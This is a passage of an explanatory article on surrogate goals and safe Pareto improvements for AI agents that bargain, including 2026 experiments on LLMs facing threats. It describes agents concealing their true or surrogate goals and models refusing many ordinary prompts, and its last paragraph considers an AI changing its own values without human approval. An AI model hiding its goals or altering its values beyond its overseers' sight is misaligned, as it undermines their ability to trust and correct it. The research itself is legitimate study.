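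Companies can't yet do this with language models. An agent's behaviour depends on billions of weights as well as its written instructions, and reading the weights and instructions doesn't reveal what the agent would have demanded under a different arrangement. A court can enforce the default contract, but it can't easily tell whether the seller's agent held out for 85 because it gave too little weight to the risk of a lawsuit or because it misjudged the buyer.

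Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that rely only on promises whose breach would be visible in the players' actions. One such promise is disarmament, in which a player rules out certain actions. A promise not to sue qualifies because a lawsuit is public, but a promise to bargain as if the lawsuit were still possible does not, because a player could break it without the breach being visible.

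Baumann expects advanced AI to make surrogate goals easier to prove, perhaps because one side could run a faithful simulation of the other. But an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, since revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the goal before the agent adopts it. Baumann also points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that each side usually doesn't know exactly how attractive different threats are to the other. In the sale, a company whose lawsuit would cost 15 could train its agent to fear a loss of only 5, and the other company might never find out.

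Oesterheld's more basic objection, which the Center on Long-Term Risk summarises, is that a safe Pareto improvement is better than a particular default, but a principal may prefer another option to both. For example, the seller does better with the default contract than with a lawsuit, but might expect to do better still by publicly committing to 85 and refusing to sign anything else.

### Tests on language models

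The first experiments with surrogate goals appeared in April 2026. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the model's user. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spend money on spreading damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared four methods:

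- They explained surrogate goals in the prompt and told the model to adopt one.
- They trained GPT-3.5 further on examples, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- They split the task into three separate prompts. The model first checked for a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as the ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version.
- They used the same three steps, but with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

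Further training matched the responses most closely, and the three-step method was almost as close. The simple prompt did much worse on every model. The three-step method has an advantage in principle, because the model that makes the decision isn't told that the threat is harmless. It did badly only with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers got usable responses in just 55 of the 101 scenarios.

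The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. A surrogate goal should not change the model's behaviour there.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5% |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Just over 5% |
| Further training | 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10% |

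The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions. The other methods had little or no such effect.

These results are encouraging for companies that want their agents to bargain as if an impasse meant going to court. A company could filter every mention of the default contract out of what its agent reads, much as the three-step method hides the surrogate threat. But the filter would have to work throughout a long negotiation, in which the other agent might bring up the contract. In the experiments, the model faced a single threat and could only give in or refuse. No other agent chose which threat to make, so the experiments don't show that a real opponent would switch to the harmless one.

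The tested models, which also included GPT-4, are now several generations old. Current models may follow such instructions more reliably. But the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that, in its informal experience, they are still mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material. It plans to test whether models make commitments that would rule out these arrangements later. Developers could also rule out the arrangements by accident. For example, the Center says that a strict ban on an AI system changing its own values without human approval would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human was available.
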